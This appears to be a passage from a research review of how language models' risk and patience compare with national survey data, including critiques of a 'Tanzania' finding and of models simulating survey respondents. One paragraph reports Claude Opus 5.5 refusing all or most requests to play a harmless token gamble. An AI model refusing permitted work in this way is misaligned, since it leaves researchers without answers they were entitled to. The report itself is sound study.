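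The figure for Gemini holds up better. Erdem and Ashok give it a present bias β of 1.13, which matches the formulas' result for answers of $100 after one year and about $300 after ten. Those answers add nothing for the first year of waiting and then about 13% for each further year. Wang, Rieger and Hens (2016), in *How time preferences differ*, found the opposite pattern among students in all 53 INTRA countries, who discounted the near future more heavily than the distant future. The pooled human medians in Erdem and Ashok's table are $200 for one year and $1,000 for ten, which give a β of about 0.60 and a δ of about 0.84. The models' median answers give a β of 1.05 and a δ of 0.90.

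The models look more patient than nearly every country on both measures, as Erdem and Ashok say, but they don't look impossibly patient.

### How Tanzania ended up beside the models

A correlation compares the pattern of two lists and ignores their level. Suppose students in some country offered exactly a tenth of the models' price for each of the eight gambles, so $6 for a 60% chance of $100 and $600 for a 60% chance of $10,000. They would be extremely risk-averse, while the models are risk-neutral, but the correlation between the two lists would be exactly 1 and the distance between them would be zero. Ignoring levels is sensible for many purposes, but here the level of the price is the attitude to risk, so this measure leaves out what it should compare.

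Erdem and Ashok say they put the answers on a common scale for the principal components, but don't mention doing so for the correlations. If they correlated the raw dollar amounts, a question with answers in the thousands would outweigh those with answers below a hundred. The next table shows how this can distort the comparison, using the model's real median answers to five of the questions and two invented countries.

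| Question | Model | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in ten years that matches $100 now | $259 | $259 | $600 |
| Price of a 60% chance of $100 | $60 | $60 | $10 |
| Price of a 90% chance of $100 | $90 | $90 | $15 |
| Price of a 60% chance of $400 | $240 | $240 | $20 |
| Price of a 60% chance of $10,000 | $6,000 | $200 | $1,500 |
| Correlation with the model | | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Average gap, as a share of the model's answer | | 19% | 93% |

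Which country a model most resembles can depend on how similarity is measured. Country A gives the same answer as the model four times out of five, and Country B never does. By correlation, Country B is still closer to the model, because its largest answer is on the same question as the model's. Country A is closer when the gap is measured as a share of the model's answer.

The correlation across all 14 questions is just as fragile. If an imaginary country gave the pooled median answer to every question, its answers would have a correlation of 0.01 with the models' medians, so the two would look unrelated. If only one of those answers changed, and its students would pay $2,500 instead of $100 for the 60% chance of $10,000, the correlation would rise to 0.94.

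Something like this could have happened in the real data. The means and standard deviations in the paper imply that the highest national median for that gamble was between roughly $870 and $2,900, many times the typical $100 but less than half the models' $6,000. Erdem and Ashok don't say which country it was or list Tanzania's answers. If it was Tanzania, that one price may be enough to explain Tanzania's place in the family tree.

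They chose correlation because it scored best on the silhouette index, which measures how cleanly the groups separate (0.917, against about 0.55 for the alternatives). This is weaker support than it seems, because a high score shows that the groups are distinct under a given measure of distance, not that the measure captures attitudes to money. All seven models gave about $6,000 for the same gamble. If the analysis used raw amounts, that one number would make the models' lists almost perfectly correlated and produce a very tight cluster.

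The principal component analysis is better evidence about Tanzania, because there Erdem and Ashok did put the answers on a common scale by converting them to standard deviations. Tanzania was still close to the models, with an extreme score on the measure that reflects gamble prices, so it's reasonable to think Tanzanian students named unusually high prices.

But measuring gaps in standard deviations lets one extreme value distort a whole question. In one country, the median student is recorded as wanting $15,000 in a year's time to give up $100 today. This looks more like an error in the data, perhaps in converting a currency, than a real preference. It raises the standard deviation for that question to $1,921, so the models' $105 and the pooled median of $200 are only 0.05 standard deviations apart, although one implies an interest rate of 5% and the other 100%. On the question about a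 60% chance of $100, the corresponding gap is 2.5 standard deviations. Two of the three questions about patience therefore hardly affect the result, and the eight about gambles largely decide it.

The number of countries also changes without explanation. The summary table covers 53, the family tree 48, and the plot of principal components 42. Eleven countries are missing from the plot, and one of them could be closer to the models than Tanzania is.

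### What is known about Tanzania

INTRA's Tanzanian respondents are all students, and Erdem and Ashok don't report how many answered, so readers can't judge how much the medians might change with a different group of students.

Part of the resemblance has some independent support. According to a summary of *The Impact of Culture on Loss Aversion* (Wang, Rieger and Hens, 2017), the INTRA students in Tanzania had a loss aversion of about 1, which means none. The average across countries was 2, and Georgia's was 7.5. Most of the models also showed no loss aversion when the possible loss was $25. However, Bosnia and Luxembourg, which is one of the richest countries in the world, also had a loss aversion of about 1, so the models resemble them as much as Tanzania on this measure.

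In the Global Preferences Survey, which uses representative samples, the eleven sub-Saharan countries, including Tanzania, are on average the most willing to take risks. This fits with high prices for gambles, as does the finding that students in poorer countries tend to be less risk-averse than students in rich ones.

Sub-Saharan Africa is less patient than the world average, however, while the models are extremely patient. Someone who finds $105 in a year as good as $100 now would choose to wait at almost every step in the survey's chain of choices and score at or near the top of the scale, closest to countries such as Sweden and the United States. If Erdem and Ashok had compared only patience, and used this survey for the comparison, they would probably have confirmed the WEIRD result.

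The choice of survey would matter even if the question stayed the same. In *Universal Time Preference*, Rieger, Wang and Hens compared INTRA with the Global Preferences Survey in the 40 countries that both cover. The share of INTRA students who would wait a month for the larger payment correlated at 0.63 with the other survey's patience score, β at 0.54, and δ at only 0.38. The country that best matches a model on δ in one survey could easily rank far lower in the other.

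Erdem and Ashok suggest that their result arises because workers in East Africa rate many of the answers used to train models, but the resemblance itself still needs to be established. They explain the difference from *Which Humans?* by arguing that Atari and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, whereas open questions let a model express its own view.

Atari and colleagues had GPT complete ten sentences beginning "I am" as an average person might. People in WEIRD countries tend to describe themselves by personal traits, while people elsewhere more often mention family and social roles. GPT's completions mostly described personal traits. The researchers also asked GPT which two of three words belong together, such as "shampoo," "hair" and "beard." GPT tended to pair words by category (hair and beard) rather than by use (hair and shampoo), and its answers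 were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

The subject of the questions explains the difference between the two findings better than their format does. The models priced gambles with a standard formula, but there is no formula for whether democracy matters more than a strong economy, so a model has to draw on what people have written, much of it in English. Both findings can therefore be true of the same model.

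### When the nearest country is far away

Tanzania is the closest country to the models because its answers are high, which tells us very little about the models. If a model's answers are at or beyond the edge of the human range, the nearest country will be whichever lies furthest out in that direction, even if the model has no connection with that country and the distance between them is large. On seven of the eight gamble questions, no country's median was higher than the models' usual answer. On the other, a 60% chance of $100, one unnamed country had a median of $88, well above the expected value.

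Which country a model resembles depends on the question. Its gamble prices resemble those of the boldest students, and its patience that of the wealthy countries at the top of the patience ranking. Any result that combines the two depends on how much weight each one gets, and nothing in the data determines the right weights. Erdem and Ashok's weights came from the number of questions INTRA happened to include on each subject and from the spread of the answers, including the $15,000 one.

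Sampling error makes the name of the closest country even less reliable. If a model falls well inside the range of national medians, a small error in one median changes little about which countries are broadly similar to it. But when the model is at the edge of that range, only one or two extreme populations are candidates for the closest match, and extreme medians are more likely than ordinary ones to result from a small sample or a faulty conversion.

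A nearest country is informative if the model is about as close to it as neighbouring countries are to each other. Researchers can check this by reporting the distance as well as the country's name, preferably in units readers can interpret. For example, Erdem and Ashok's result is better described as "the models would pay $60 for a gamble that students in a typical country price at about $14" than as "Tanzania". The 2023 studies come closer to passing this test, at least for political attitudes, where Atari and colleagues found GPT particularly close to WEIRD populations. Atari and colleagues also put all 262 variables on a common scale, and Durmus and colleagues weighted each question equally, so no single answer could dominate the result as one $10,000 gamble can.

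## Do models have a stable risk attitude, and is it changing?

We can say which country a model resembles only if the model has a stable risk attitude. Suppose its answers resemble those of Germans when a question mentions the sure payment first, and those of Kenyans when the same question mentions the gamble first. The model then doesn't consistently resemble either country, but a study that used only one order would report that it does.

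People's answers also shift with wording. This does limited harm in a survey like the GPS, because everyone hears the same questions, and a wording effect that is equal across countries cancels out when we compare them. But comparing a country with a model doesn't remove the effect, because the model may react to the wording more strongly or in the opposite direction. A model's answers can vary somewhat with wording, but the variation should be smaller than the differences between countries.

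### Orderly choices that depend on the wording

A chooser can be consistent in two ways. Her choices can fit together, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. They can also stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was much more consistent in the first way than the second. They had it divide 100 points between two risky assets at 25 sets of prices, and its choices fit together better than those of Americans doing the same tasks. But its consistency dropped significantly when they quoted prices as points per unit rather than units per point, though the points could buy the same amounts either way.

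Buchanan and Foster find the same combination in twelve later models. Their portfolio task measures risk aversion with this formula:

V = μ − b(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is a portfolio's expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation (how widely returns spread around the average), and b is the weight on risk. The paper uses β for this weight, but this report uses b because β already stands for present bias. Someone with b = 0 considers only the expected return, and a higher b means more risk aversion. Someone with b = 0.0046 finds a portfolio with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20% as good as one with 12% and 40%, and anyone more risk-averse chooses the first.

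All twelve models had a positive b. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B had the lowest, at 0.0031, and would take the bolder portfolio. Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral, had the highest, at 0.0114, and would take the safer one, as would GPT-4o, at 0.007.

The models' choices were mostly consistent. No model favoured a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative, and preferences were rarely circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Buchanan and Foster report a lowest transitivity score of 0.957, where 1 means no circular preferences, but their table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857, or about one circular preference in every seven tests.

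Models did worse when the choices changed in irrelevant ways. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others shouldn't affect the choice between those two. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122 out of 1 on this test, which by the paper's formula corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds of choosing one of the original portfolios over the other. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, 0.920, which corresponds to a change of about 17%.

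The order of the options also affected the models' choices. When both labels described the same portfolio, most models put nearly all the probability on one label. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since the user gets the same portfolio either way, and write that it happens only when the portfolios are identical, but their appendix shows that it also happens when they differ. Across the seven models whose internal scores they could read, the position of an option decided 14% of the choices in which a higher return came with a higher risk. When the two portfolios were about equally attractive, it decided 42%. The estimates of b correct for this, but a user who asks once gets an answer based on only one order.

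They also reworded the question for the same seven models, once as a compact list and once in slightly different sentences. The estimates of b were:

| Model | Original wording | Compact list | New sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
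| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the second most risk-averse model with the original wording but almost risk-neutral with the compact list. Ministral would switch to the riskier portfolio in the example above. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B hardly change between the two versions. Some models therefore do have a stable risk attitude on this task, but one has to check each model.

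Some models' patience also depends on how the choice is presented. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports now-or-later choices by 30 models, some of which were severely biased by the order of the options. Changing the surrounding scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others.

### From caution to the expected value

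Mikaelson and colleagues gave their gamble, a 50% chance of 20 tokens, to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. They varied the order of the options, the answer format, whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time, and whether they asked for reasoning. The average certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure is effectively risk-neutral if ties go to the sure sum. The risk coefficient r fell from about 0.29 for GPT-4.1 to essentially 0 for GPT-5.6, a difference that would be large between two human populations.

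The smaller models' scores changed less steadily. The "nano" version fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, while "mini" rose from 7.23 in GPT-4 to 10.02 in GPT-4.1. Mikaelson and colleagues call 10.02 risk-seeking, which seems wrong because a risk-neutral model would score 10 if it chose at random in a tie and 10.5 if it always gambled in a tie. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes scored within half a token of 9.5.

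The answers also became more stable. For four current models, the researchers added 37 rewrites of the prompt, including versions in the style of a legal contract, a game show and a detective novel. They also tried 31 extra sentences, such as "It is a Tuesday" or a remark that the user's poker group will see the answer. The table gives the spread of each model's answers in tokens, so larger numbers mean less stable answers.

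| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Rewritten prompt | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Extra sentence | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Order of options | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts together or separate | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models. Showing it the sure amounts together rather than separately moves its answer by 1.46 tokens, nearly as much as the change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1. One sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the others, but this must be a slip, because the figures are standard deviations and maximum differences, and lower values mean more stable behaviour, according to a caption elsewhere in the paper.

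The zeros for the other three need some caution. The rows for rewritten prompts and extra sentences leave out the most variable fifth of the results, so a few sentences may have had an effect. Every version also describes the gamble as a chance to win something, and describing the same outcomes as losses can matter far more. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Gernand (2026) found that loss wording cut the share of safe choices by 27 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model. The six models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are older than the steady ones in the table, and nobody has yet shown that the newer models stay steady under loss wording.

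### A preference or a procedure?

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the new steadiness comes from the model working out the expected value and picking the larger number. That calculation gives the same result however someone phrases the question. In support of this, the older GPT models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier.

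Older models could usually calculate expected value, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain most of their caution. The study compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and two other models classified the explanations behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value. Most of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these explanations, and it was rarely wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 and Llama 3.3 stated one less often. Many older models correctly identified which option paid more on average but chose the other because of the story around the gamble.

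Newer models more often ignore the scenario when explaining their choices. When GPT-4o chose the option with the higher expected value, 35% of its explanations never engaged with the scenario, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6. As the researchers point out, a model's written explanation may not be the real cause of its choice, but in six of the seven families, the newer model's choices also depart less often from the expected value.

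Models can also be steady without calculating averages. When the bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank, models refused the gamble even on favorable terms, and rewording shifted their switching point by only 1% to 6% of the payoff range. When the bad outcome was just a smaller number, such as fewer trips or less revenue, rewording moved cautious answers by 15% to 24%. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model is steady when the scenario points to a single rule, whatever the rule is. The question from the saver with a year's wages in the bank doesn't point to a single rule, so a model's answer may depend on the wording.

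### Larger sums, other people and pensions

Risk neutrality in the token game doesn't carry over to large amounts of money. In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues offered a gamble that pays either half or one and a half times its expected value, and raised the expected value from $10 to $10 million. The last column uses the constant relative risk aversion formula to convert the risk premiums into r.

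| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Change in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0 to 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.7 to 1.9 |

The prompt stated the expected value, so poor arithmetic can't explain these premiums. Under the formula, r should stay the same at every stake, but for these models it doesn't. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutrality throughout. Factors other than the stake also matter. Sonnet 5 scores a neutral 9.50 in the token game but shows a 10% premium on a $10 gamble, where the instructions also differ.

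Five of the nine models in the token game were more cautious when playing for a human than for themselves. Of these five, only Gemini 3.8 Flash became clearly more cautious still when each token was worth $10 to that person. Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro played almost the same way for a human as for themselves, but became slightly more cautious when the human's tokens were worth money. Going from a model's own tokens to a person's money lowered the certainty equivalent by 1.42 tokens for Kimi K3, 1.20 for Opus 5, 1.06 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.27 for Sonnet 5. It made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

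The researchers included Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro partly to see whether Chinese training and regulation lead models to value AI resources differently. The three reacted differently when the tokens stood for extra computing power. Kimi became more cautious when playing for itself, GLM became more cautious only when playing for another AI, and DeepSeek moved slightly towards the gamble. When they played for a human, their certainty equivalents were 7.76 for Kimi, 8.34 for GLM and 9.46 for DeepSeek. American models cover almost the same range, from 7.98 for Opus 5 to 9.58 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, so a developer's nationality is a poor predictor of how cautious its model is. All three Chinese models do switch gradually, choosing the sure amount more and more often as it rises, as people do, whereas most of the other models switch completely at a single amount.

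Mikaelson and colleagues also put the gamble into 13 realistic scenarios, including drought-resistant crops, a subway extension and an AI system's own computing budget. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro treated all but one of them as plain numbers. The exception for all three was a teachers' pension fund, the scenario closest to the saver's question. There, the model chooses between a fund with a guaranteed annual return for ten years and a fund that will return either 12% or 2% a year, with equal probability.

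In one published reply, GPT-5.6 Sol chooses a certain 5.5% return over a risky fund that is equally likely to return 12% or 2%. The researchers put the risk-neutral point at 7%, the average of the two returns, but compounding makes the choice more cautious than that figure suggests. After ten years, each dollar in the risky fund has grown to $3.11 or $1.22, an average of $2.16, which a certain return of 8% would match. At 5.5%, the dollar grows to only $1.71. Preferring that implies an r above 2, whereas the same model's r was about 0 in the token game. The model cites the duty to protect teachers' retirement savings, so it may be following a norm about pension managers and might not advise a 25-year-old saver the same way.

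Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 scenarios. Its largest shifts came when the gamble was over an AI's own autonomy, influence, energy or computing power. In the autonomy scenario, its stated reason was that it shouldn't try to maximise its independence. That may be a good reason to turn down the gamble, but we can't infer much from it about how Opus 5 would invest someone's savings.

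Its successor, Opus 5.5, often didn't answer. All requests to play the token game for itself ended in refusal, as did 69% of requests to play for a human. Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 requests. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5.5's refusals as extreme risk aversion, but refusing isn't the same as choosing the sure amount, and they rightly leave the model out of their main analysis. The refusal rate also depended on wording. In the autonomy scenario, it was 89% when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The refusals came from a safety filter that returns no explanation, so their cause is unknown.

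### Why the studies disagree

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report a trend that seems opposite to the move towards risk neutrality. They put six classic questions about preferences to twelve models from four families, 100 times each. Larger and more advanced models gave fewer "rational" answers, and the more advanced ones gave significantly more human-like answers than their predecessors. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. But on ten questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, the more advanced models gave more rational answers.

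In one of Bini and colleagues' preference questions, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In a separate choice, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The two choices lead to the same final amounts, but most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues classify that pattern as human-like and taking the sure option both times as rational, so their rational category includes risk-averse answers. A risk-neutral chooser finds all the options equally good and could give answers that fit any category, so a rise in human-like answers doesn't mean that models became less risk-neutral.

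The studies also cover models from different years. Bini and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4 is among the most advanced models in their study, but its generation is the oldest in Mikaelson and colleagues' comparison of OpenAI models. Models may have become more human-like until about 2024 and less so afterwards, though nobody has asked both sets of models the same questions.

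The same model can show different risk attitudes in different tasks. Erdem and Ashok asked seven models, including GPT-4o, to price gambles, and the prices nearly always equalled the expected value. In the portfolio task, GPT-4o is clearly risk-averse. The portfolio question states each expected return, and a risk-neutral model only has to pick the higher one, so difficulty can't explain the difference. More likely, words like "portfolio" and "standard deviation" lead the model to draw on ordinary investment advice, which treats risk as a drawback. The pension scenario had the same effect on much newer models.

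Buchanan and Foster required one-letter answers, which might also have affected their results. When they let four small models reason first, b fell for two and rose for two, and the position bias grew in all four. Training may matter more than whether a model reasons before answering. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models and found two groups. Reasoning models behaved close to rationally and were unaffected by order and gain-loss wording, while conversational models were sensitive to both. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key difference. This fits the results for GPT-5.6, which was steady even with its extended reasoning mode off. It may also explain why Buchanan and Foster, who chose only "non-thinking" models, found so much sensitivity to order.

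### Matching a moving target

A strictly risk-neutral model doesn't resemble any population in INTRA, and its nearest country is only the one whose students are closest to neutral. People within a country also differ widely from one another, while GPT-5.6 Sol gives practically the same answer every time, so at best it resembles one unusual person.

A match between a model and a country also applies only to the version tested. GPT-4.1 was noticeably cautious in the token game and GPT-5.6 isn't, so a country that resembled the first on this task won't resemble the second. Even for one model, the match may hold for small sums and fail for large ones. A result such as "the model answers like Germans" should therefore be reported with the model's version, the task and the stakes. It should also come from tests that use several wordings and both orders of the options, with the spread reported.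 If Germany and Kenya both fall within that spread, the result doesn't show that the model resembles one more than the other.

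## Can a model answer as people in a given country would?

Researchers can prompt a model to answer as a 40-year-old woman in Nairobi, then compare its answers with those of real women there. If simulated respondents were accurate, economists could survey a country without going there to conduct slow, expensive interviews, and an assistant could estimate what a user there would probably want.

### Simulating the Global Preferences Survey

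*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* tests this on the Global Preferences Survey (GPS). For each real respondent, the researchers wrote a short persona giving age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive skill. They told the model that it was taking a survey and should make its own choice, then asked it the GPS questions, including the chains of five offers, with amounts in local currency. They sent each question as a separate request, without the simulated respondent's earlier answers. Most runs used the local language, and Google's translation service supplied nearly all the text. The simulation covered 42 languages.

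The study tested seven models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. It counts eight because it ran GPT-4o mini again, with English prompts. The researchers collected the answers between August 2024 and October 2025, so the results don't cover the current generation of models.

They left out Morocco and Cambodia, which leaves 74 countries. Within each country they simulated only people interviewed in the most common survey language, and kept only those for whom all eight runs gave usable answers. These filters removed almost nobody in most of Europe, but left 288 of 1,000 respondents in Rwanda and 316 of 1,000 in South Africa. Several of the countries that lost at least half their sample are in sub-Saharan Africa, the region with the highest risk-taking in the GPS.

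One run also had a programming error. When GPT-4o mini rated its willingness to wait or to take risks at 0, the script treated the answer as missing and repeated the question until it got a higher number. The most cautious and least patient simulated people therefore moved up the scale. The researchers fixed the error before the later runs, but they didn't repeat the first one.

### Predicting individuals

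Within countries, the models' predicted scores nearly always correlated positively with real scores for risk-taking and patience, but not for trust. The correlation, calculated separately for each country and each run, was positive in 98.7% of cases for risk-taking, 97.3% for patience and only about half for trust.

But a positive correlation can be tiny, so the researchers measured the strength of the link by regressing people's real scores on the predicted ones. They repeated the regressions holding country, personal characteristics, or both constant. The table shows the average coefficients across the eight runs.

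| Held constant | Risk-taking | Patience |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.213 | 0.071 |
| Country | 0.208 | 0.091 |
| Gender, age and cognitive skill | 0.028 | −0.021 |
| All of these | 0.014 | 0.019 |

A coefficient of 0.213 means that if a model rates one person a point higher than another, the first person's real score is 0.213 points higher on average. If the simulated scores have a standard deviation of 1, as the real ones do, the first row also gives the correlation across the whole sample.

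That correlation is lower than the 0.30 for risk-taking and 0.37 for patience that national averages alone achieve. A statistical formula that adds gender, age and maths skill, and so uses almost all the information in the persona, reaches about 0.41 for risk-taking. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the formula was fitted to the survey's answers, while the models relied on what they learned in training. Still, anyone who has the survey data will predict individuals' answers better without a language model.

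In the third row, which compares people of the same gender, age and cognitive skill who may live in different countries, the coefficient for risk-taking falls by 87%, to almost nothing. It would be higher if the models' answers reflected differences between countries, such as Kenyans taking more risks than Germans. The models' limited success comes from applying general rules, such as that young men take more risks than old women, and their answers add very little about the country.

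The models' predictions of patience would have been better, on average, if they had not varied by country. The coefficient rises from 0.071 to 0.091 when people are compared only within countries, and it is slightly negative when only personal characteristics are held constant.

### Age and gender rules that are too strong

The researchers also checked whether simulated differences between groups had the same direction as the real ones. A case counted as a match if both differences were statistically significant with the same sign, or if neither was significant. Across all six GPS preferences, differences by gender, age and cognitive skill matched in 77.1% of cases. For risk-taking and patience alone, they matched in 47 of 48 cases.

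However, the simulations often get the size of the differences wrong. In the real survey, each extra point of self-rated maths skill is associated with a risk score 0.05 higher among otherwise similar people. In the simulations, the increase is 0.18 to 0.24. For patience, the real figure is 0.03 and the simulated ones range from 0.17 to 0.29. When a persona mentions someone's cognitive skill, the model seems to treat it as a major part of that person's character.

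This kind of exaggeration can even produce a match by accident. In the survey, women are slightly less patient than men overall, and all eight runs match this difference. But among men and women of the same age and maths skill, five of the eight runs make women more patient. The runs probably matched the overall difference because women rate their maths skill lower and the models gave those ratings far too much weight.

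Other simulations have the same problem. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) cites a benchmark, based on an American survey and the World Values Survey, in which models relied on people's identities more than the real answers justified.

The models also seem to predict much the same gap in caution between men and women everywhere. For most of them, the predicted gap had no clear relationship with a country's gender stereotypes. The real gap does vary. In the GPS, men and women differ more in their preferences in richer and more gender-equal countries. A model that predicts the same gap everywhere will therefore overstate women's caution most where the real gap is small. This could explain why all eight runs, relative to the survey, made women look more cautious in countries with strong gender stereotypes than in countries with weak ones. It is a simpler explanation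 than the researchers' suggestion that models have absorbed local gender norms.

### Predicting countries

In this study, the match with the real survey got worse when answers were averaged. This is unusual, because averaging a thousand people's answers normally improves a prediction by canceling out individual errors. Averaging also removes the differences in age and gender that the models handle fairly well, leaving mostly how they represent the country.

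To test how well the models capture culture, the researchers used 15 published scales, such as Geert Hofstede's index of individualism. For each scale, they split the countries into a high and a low half and compared the two halves in the real and simulated data. The differences matched in 49.6% of cases, about what chance would produce if every difference were significant. The rate was 68% for risk-taking and 58% for patience. Matches were rare on two of the most relevant scales, Hofstede's "uncertainty avoidance," which measures how uncomfortable a society is with ambiguity, and "long-term orientation." The difference in risk-taking between countries high and low in uncertainty avoidance matched in only one run of eight, as did the difference in patience between countries high and low in long-term orientation.

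The researchers then used the simulated data to try to reproduce 35 published findings about countries and 18 about individuals. A country finding counted as reproduced if the simulated correlation was significant at the 10% level and had the right sign. The table gives the results for the seven models in local languages, along with two of the correlations. "Family ties" measures how strong family bonds are in a country.

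| | Patience and national income | Risk-taking and family ties | Country findings reproduced (of 35) | Individual findings reproduced (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real survey | 0.63 | 0.34 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.29 | 0.07 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.03 | 0.07 | 1 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.45 | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.07 | 0.27 | 6 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.06 | 0.56 | 9 | 11 |
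| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.17 | 0.16 | 5 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 8 | 12 |

The link between patience and national income is one of the strongest patterns in the GPS, and most of the models do not reproduce it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers reverse it. GPT-4o's answers show the right direction, but the correlation is less than half as strong as in the survey. The models do better on risk-taking, where all of them get the sign of the correlation with family ties right.

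Over all eight runs, the models reproduced 53 of 280 country results, or 19%. (The paper's table gives a total of 58, but its counts add up to 53.) Random numbers would reproduce about 5% of the country results, so the models contain some information about countries, though not enough to replace a survey. The models reproduced 65% of the individual findings.

Simulating more respondents wouldn't help. When the researchers randomly split each country's simulated people into two halves, the two sets of national averages correlated at 0.99, so the averages are already precise, though wrong. The models also make different errors. Their predictions about cultural differences have an average correlation of only 0.30 with one another, compared with 0.82 for predictions about age, gender and skill. A researcher who simulates a country with GPT-4o could therefore reach different conclusions from one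 who uses DeepSeek.

Newer models weren't clearly better. Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced fewer findings than Gemini 2.0 Flash at both levels. GPT-4o mini reproduced only one country finding, perhaps partly because of the programming error, though it tied for the best result on individuals.

### Richer countries fit slightly better

Predictions matched the real answers more closely in richer countries and in those with better digital infrastructure. The researchers thought the amount of text from a country might matter, and used its population and number of internet users as rough measures. Neither clearly affected the correlation between predicted and real answers. If the volume of text were decisive, predictions should have been closer for India and Indonesia than for small rich countries.

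Income has a small effect, at least on the correlation between predicted and real scores. By the study's estimates, that correlation is only about 0.02 higher for a country ten times richer than another. Some of this difference may come from the survey rather than the models. If people in poorer countries found the questions harder or the interviews went less smoothly, their answers would contain more noise, and even a perfect prediction would correlate with them less.

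Simulated national averages were also closer to the real ones in richer countries, by about a tenth of a standard deviation for a tenfold difference in income. Noise can't easily explain this result, though, because random errors mostly cancel out in an average. The models probably are a little more accurate about rich countries.

A smaller study, *Beyond WEIRD* (2025), had similar results. GPT-4 simulated people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates answering questions about sustainability, women's employment and financial literacy. The average answers were reasonably close to the real ones in all three countries, but the correlations across questions tended to be weaker outside the United States. The simulated people were also more financially literate than the real ones. This would be a problem for questions about gambles, because simulated people who understand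 expected values better than real people do will look less risk-averse.

Models sometimes estimate country averages fairly well on other subjects. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared simulated and real averages for the 27 countries of the European Union. Anthropic's Claude did best, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.65 on two indices unrelated to risk. On one of these, Claude ranked the countries fairly well, but its answers were too low on average.

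A correlation isn't affected by levels, so it can't reveal that kind of error or show whether the differences between countries are the right size. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) distinguishes flattening, where simulated countries are too similar, from caricature, where they are too different. It compares the divergence among simulated populations with the divergence among real ones, and flags countries where the simulated figure is less than 0.5 or more than 1.5 times the human figure.

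### Populations with too little variety

A model might get Nigeria's average right but still give the same answer for every Nigerian. This would be a serious failure in representing risk attitudes, which Falk and colleagues found vary far more within countries than between them.

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) measured this loss of variety with World Values Survey questions, which concern values, trust and politics, not gambles. Each persona was about 60 words long and described a real respondent from one of twelve countries, including how traditional, trusting and socially active the person was. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do, and 0 means they all give the same answer.

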